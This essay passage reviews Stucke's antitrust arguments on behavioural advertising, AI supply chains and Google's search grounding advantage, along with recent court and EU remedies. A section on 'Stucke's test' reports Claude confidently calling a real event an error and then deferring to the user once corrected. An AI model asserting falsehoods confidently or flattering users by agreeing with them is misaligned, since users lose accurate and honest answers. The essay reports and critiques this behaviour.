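*Breaking Away* proposes remedies ranging from closer monitoring by competition authorities to a ban on the surveillance that behavioural advertising requires. Kirk (2023), who reviewed the book favourably, points out that it leaves open how strict the law should be and what type of law to use. She adds that the measures depend on effective enforcement, which is hard to achieve across borders.

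Stucke was more specific in his 2023 Senate testimony. He proposed that people should have four rights, which they could use without penalty:

- Companies would need their consent, given in advance, to collect and use personal data for behavioural advertising.
- They could stop a company from profiling them by combining data from its different services or from outside sources, with exceptions such as credit reports.
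- They could refuse personalised services.
- They could limit from the start what a company collects for purposes other than advertising.

The first right matters most to his argument because it would reduce the profit from tracking. Stucke points to Apple, which since 2021 has made apps ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refuse when asked clearly. In a 2025 article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he also proposed a ban on manipulative designs that wear people down until they agree.

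Consent rules can also help the largest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and that Google's share grew. Pinto, Sokol and Zhu warn regulators in *The Antitrust and Privacy Interface* (2024) against assuming that privacy rules promote competition. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for applying its own consent rule in a way that burdened other companies' apps and hurt small publishers most.

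Stucke proposes that data a company collects on its own service no longer be treated more leniently than data it gets from elsewhere. A newspaper knows what its readers do on its website but needs outside trackers to learn what they do next, whereas Google and Meta can follow people across many services of their own. Equal treatment would remove Google and Meta's legal advantage but leave a practical one, since people may be more willing to give consent to a service they use every day than to a company they have never heard of.

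Small advertisers could also lose. *Benefits of Tailored Advertising* (2026), by the advertising industry group NAI, cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues. They estimated that without data from outside the platforms, the typical cost of winning a customer would rise by roughly a third, with small advertisers hurt most. The experiment measured the data's value to advertisers, not to the people who see the ads. Alessandro Acquisti disputes the industry's claim that everyone benefits. His testimony to the FTC is the subject of LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*. In experiments, he and his colleagues found that products in targeted ads tended to come from lower-quality sellers and cost more than alternatives people could find by searching.

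### What the law requires so far

European law has adopted some of Stucke's proposals. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent before they combine personal data across their services, and they must offer people who refuse an equivalent but less personalised version. Meta instead asked European users either to pay for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements or to accept personalised ones. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025, and Meta later agreed to offer a free version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. This is close to what Stucke means by "without penalty". But the Act still allows behavioural advertising, and Stucke expects companies to keep competing for data as long as it is profitable.

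In 2025, Stucke examined 20 US state privacy laws and found that 18 let people opt out of targeted advertising and profiling, or soon would. Most people never change a default, so a right to opt out protects far fewer of them than an opt-in requirement would. California's law also lets a platform keep using most of its data about what people do on its own service, which Stucke thinks favours the data-opolies.

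The rules on personalised prices are weaker. Since May 2022, sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither rule limits what the seller can charge, and a shopper who reads the notice still does not know whether other people are paying less.

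## Competition in markets for AI models

AI could end the dominance of data-opolies by giving people another way to search, shop and work. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (2025), Stucke and Ezrachi ask whether that will happen, or whether Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft will come to control AI too. They see a serious risk that these companies will control AI, but do not think it inevitable.

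### From chips to applications

The article concerns foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many applications. Developers need chips, computing power and data to build one, and other firms then build products on it. The market shares below are the ones Stucke and Ezrachi use, and they date from 2021 to 2024.

| Layer | What it supplies | Leading firms |
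|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, about 80% (2024) |
| Cloud computing | Rented computing power in data centres | Amazon 39%, Microsoft 21%, Google 7% (2021) |
| Data | Text, images and other training material | Firms that gather public data or own private collections |
| Foundation models | The trained models | Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral |
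| Applications | Products for businesses and consumers | Many firms |

Stucke and Ezrachi worry that a company with power in one layer can extend that power to the next. If every layer had many competing companies and no company operated in more than one layer, a firm that got bad terms from one supplier could switch to another.

Computing power was the main bottleneck when they wrote. Nvidia could not meet demand, so its choice of customers could affect which developers succeeded. Developers could rent chips from a cloud company instead, but some waited months. Others formed partnerships in which the cloud company invested in the developer and the developer bought computing from it. Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, while Google and Amazon had invested over $2 billion and $4 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive said that if OpenAI disappeared,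 his company could carry on the work alone.

A company that owns both a model and applications can also squeeze the profits of independent applications that use its model. Suppose a language-learning app charges $10 a month, spends $5 on staff and marketing, and pays $3 to use a model, leaving a profit of $2. The model's owner then launches its own language app and raises the model fee to $5, which eliminates the independent app's profit. The owner's app pays the same fee, but the money stays within the group. The owner could also give the independent app slower answers or an older model, or make it harder to find in an app store.

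Stucke and Ezrachi quote contract terms from OpenAI, Google and Meta that restrict customers from using the companies' models to develop competing ones. A start-up can therefore use these models to disrupt banking or education, but not to develop a model that competes with its supplier's.

Stucke and his co-author also expect a version of the data feedback loop, in which applications send their users' requests to the model, the developer trains on them, and the improved model attracts more applications. This part of the argument is weaker, because OpenAI has said since 2023 that it does not train on what customers send through its API unless they agree.

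### The Venus flytrap

Stucke and Ezrachi describe a business strategy in which a company opens its platform to attract developers and customers, then imposes worse terms once they depend on it. They name the strategy after the Venus flytrap, a plant that lures insects with sweet sap and then snaps shut.

Their example is Android, Google's phone software, which began as an open system and grew to run on about 75% of the world's mobile devices. By then, manufacturers could hardly sell a phone without Google's app store. To get the store, manufacturers had to use Google's version of Android and install Google's search engine and browser. Google also charged app developers fees of 15% to 30%.

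AI companies could do the same. OpenAI started as a non-profit meant to counterbalance Google, but it kept the details of GPT-4 secret. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said people could do great harm with such powerful models. Meta let people download Llama 2 but withheld the training data and code, and some researchers call such partial releases "open-washing". Neither company had built a complete flytrap, since developers could still move to another model. But moving becomes harder as a model adapts to an application's users and their preferences.

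Better evidence came in July 2026, when the European Commission found that other companies' AI agents could not work as well on Android phones as Google's Gemini, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies* (2026). The Commission ordered Google to let people start rival agents by voice and to let those agents do background tasks, such as booking a restaurant through another app. Google objected that this would remove safeguards such as its vetting of outside assistants. It also argues that Android is already open, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). If the Commission is right, Google's power over phones was already helping its AI product.

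### The forecast in late 2026

Stucke and Ezrachi list several developments that could keep AI markets open:

- Developers may need less data and computing power. The French company Mistral said it had trained a model for about $22 million that performed similarly to OpenAI's, which cost $50 million to $100 million.
- Applications may be able to switch easily between models, including open ones.
- Models may become a commodity. Most of the value would then lie in adapting them to particular tasks, which may take cheaper chips.
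- AI lowers the cost of writing software and producing content, which helps new firms enter other markets.

By late 2026 the forecast of entrenchment looked partly right. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is among the five companies that Stucke and Ezrachi feared would dominate. The other four, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple, had money, data and existing customers but had not produced models as strong.

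OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on large companies for computing power and money. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. It kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Google and Amazon had also invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. A developer with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to control, but the large companies can profit from AI without owning the best model.

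Cheap Chinese models are a stronger challenge to the forecast. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so customers can download a model and run it themselves. Nobody can then cut off that copy or charge more for it, though developers could still do so with later versions. According to the news site The Record, a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models. The best of them are some months behind the leading American models but good enough for many applications.

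The committee chairs called the trend a security risk and proposed barring the models from federal contract work, so political decisions may limit this source of competition. Users still need chips or cloud servers to run a downloaded model, so open weights reduce the power of model developers much more than that of Nvidia or the cloud companies.

Stucke and Ezrachi want courts and agencies to consider a company's power across all its connected products, instead of one market at a time. They suggest considering structural separation more often, which would stop a company from owning businesses in two layers, but they do not settle which businesses to separate. They also favour rules set in advance, better-resourced enforcers, international cooperation, and public grants and loans for new competitors. They warn that competition can push companies to release models before dealing with the risks,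 so having more developers would not necessarily make AI safer.

### Why chatbots need search engines

In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2026), Stucke makes a more specific argument about Google. A language model learns from data collected up to a certain date, and frequent retraining would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore use grounding, which means giving the model retrieved material, such as current search results, to base its answer on. The chatbot turns a question into search queries, sends them to a search engine and writes its answer from the results. Google typically supplies only the first ten.

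Poor search results lead to poor answers from the AI models that rely on them. Stucke argues that Google's results are the best, especially for recent events and unusual questions, because Google has about 90% of the search market outside China and learns from what its users click. His figures come from the US government's monopoly case against Google. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need 17.5 years to collect the click-and-query data that Google collects in 13 months. Of 3.7 million phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% were searched only on Google and under 5% only on Bing. Google therefore has records of many unusual searches that Bing lacks, though the figures do not measure how much worse Bing's results are.

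Gemini uses a quick version of Google's search technology called FastSearch, which Google does not offer directly to other companies. Google does sell grounding to its cloud customers, with a limit of one million queries a day, but it turned down OpenAI's request for a partnership. Stucke thinks Google could also give rivals worse results or charge them more. If people noticed that Gemini knew more about recent events, they would switch to it, and Google would gain still more data.

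Stucke also worries that people will see fewer points of view. If Google moves a newspaper to the second page of its results, few readers will find it, and a chatbot that gets only the first ten results will not use it either. Someone who leaves Google for a chatbot to find a different view may get the same selection.

News publishers have little power to bargain with Google over AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with its search results. To keep its articles out of them, a publisher has to leave the search results altogether. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025 and blamed the summaries for a fall of more than 33% in its traffic. Google says the summaries help people discover more content. Much of the damage to newspapers came before AI Overviews existed, since their US advertising revenue fell by 80% between 2006 and 2022.

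### Stucke's test

In October 2025 Stucke asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess a blog post summarising his argument. The post mentioned the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk a month earlier. Gemini got this right, but ChatGPT and Claude wrongly flagged it as an error. Claude, whose training data ended in January 2025, added that the supposed error "significantly undermines the author's credibility". After Stucke corrected it, Claude called the exchange "a profound lesson in epistemic humility" and agreed that Google's automatic grounding gave Gemini a competitive advantage.

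The test is a good example of a chatbot being confidently wrong about the news, but weak evidence about Google's search index. Major news outlets had covered the killing for weeks, so Bing could have found it too. Claude and ChatGPT could both search the web by then, but they probably did not. Developers do not need Google's help to change when their chatbots search. Claude's later agreement adds little, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A better test would ask a single model many obscure questions about recent events and change only the search engine.

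### Access on fair terms

In *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a post published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Stucke proposes requiring Google to let rival models draw on its search index automatically, as Gemini does, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Owners of patents that every phone maker needs often promise to license them on similar terms. Google could still charge for access, but it could not set an unreasonable price or keep better results for Gemini. A court or regulator would have to settle disputes over the price and check that rivals' results were as fast and complete as Gemini's.

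Letting every developer buy Google's results at a fair price would probably do more for competition between chatbots than for diversity of views. Fewer developers would pay for another search engine or build their own, so more answers would draw on the same top results.

Alternatives exist. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing, and some developers use Brave, a smaller search company with its own index. OpenAI started building an index because it had quality problems with outside suppliers. But Google estimated in 2020 that replicating its search engine would cost Apple about $20 billion. Brave says that neither Google nor Bing makes its search engine broadly available to other businesses, though Brave has an interest in saying so.

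Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law & Economics argued in 2024 that OpenAI's success counts against the idea that data entrenches incumbents in AI markets, since Google and Meta had far more data about people. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that personal data produces the best models. It is a weaker answer to Stucke's point about grounding, because even a well-trained model needs fresh information to answer questions about the news.

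Stucke has little hope that US courts will solve the problem. The government began investigating Google in 2019, sued in 2020 and won in August 2024, then waited another year for a remedy. Private plaintiffs mostly fail at the first step of the rule of reason. His own remedy faces a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court has held since 2004 that even a monopolist rarely has a duty to deal with its rivals.

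Stucke would prefer new legislation based on two bipartisan bills introduced in Congress in 2021. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have made it presumptively illegal for a dominant platform to favour its own products. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act could have stopped Google from owning both the leading search engine and a model that relies on it. Neither bill got a floor vote, so he wants states to pass similar laws, although he notes that the president is trying to stop states from regulating AI.

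### What courts and regulators have ordered

Judge Amit Mehta decided the remedies in the Google search case in September 2025. He banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data, including a one-time snapshot of data from its index, and to sell them search results on ordinary commercial terms. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine.

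The judge was cautious partly because he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Stucke calls this reasoning "baffling", because those companies need search results themselves. He also objects that the judge did not forbid Google from favouring its own products. Because no publisher had testified, the judge did not let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI while staying in its search results.

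Stucke is right that a single snapshot is of little use for recent news. But the order to sell search results is closer to his own remedy, and he gives it little weight in his essay. The evidence on whether AI threatens Google's search business is also mixed. Google searches through Apple's Safari browser fell for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, while Google's US searches rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews.

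Both sides appealed. The enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October 2026 Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly finding itself, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Banning these payments might bring rival search engines more users, but would not by itself give chatbots access to Google's results.

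The EU has gone further on data. The Commission's July 2026 orders also require Google to start sharing anonymised search data with some rivals by January 2027. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* that chatbots that can search the web are eligible. Rijo (2026) adds in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries from EU rivals' data* that rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Daily records avoid the main weakness of the American snapshot, but they describe past searches, so a chatbot developer would still need a search engine for live results.

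The order also creates a conflict between sharing data and protecting privacy, because unusual queries are especially valuable to a small rival but can reveal who typed them. Google wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data. It says the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without their consent. It has asked an EU court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

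A week after those orders, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services too favourably in search. Stucke wants US states to copy the Digital Markets Act, the law behind that decision. The decision concerns the rankings Google shows to users, so it does not settle whether Google may give Gemini better grounding than its rivals get.

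### Wider risks from AI

In 2023 Senate testimony on pricing software, Stucke also quoted a statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by many academics and AI executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Stucke's own examples concerned bureaucracy. An insurer might be unable to explain premiums set by software that weighs thousands of personal details, including social media posts. If its competitors used similar software, a customer would have nobody to appeal to and nowhere else to go. People who were refused a job, bail or home care might not even know that software had made the decision. He feared that people would lose autonomy as such systems became harder to avoid, and he noted that the US government's principles for AI were not binding.

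He also cited a now-dated 2023 estimate by the Future of Life Institute that only about 100 researchers worldwide worked full time on making AI safe, although private investment in AI had been nearly $100 billion the year before. Stucke does not explain in his testimony how AI could cause human extinction, and his examples of unaccountable insurers and employers are not evidence that it could. His proposals, which include privacy rights and stronger merger law, address companies' power over individuals much more directly than the risk of extinction.
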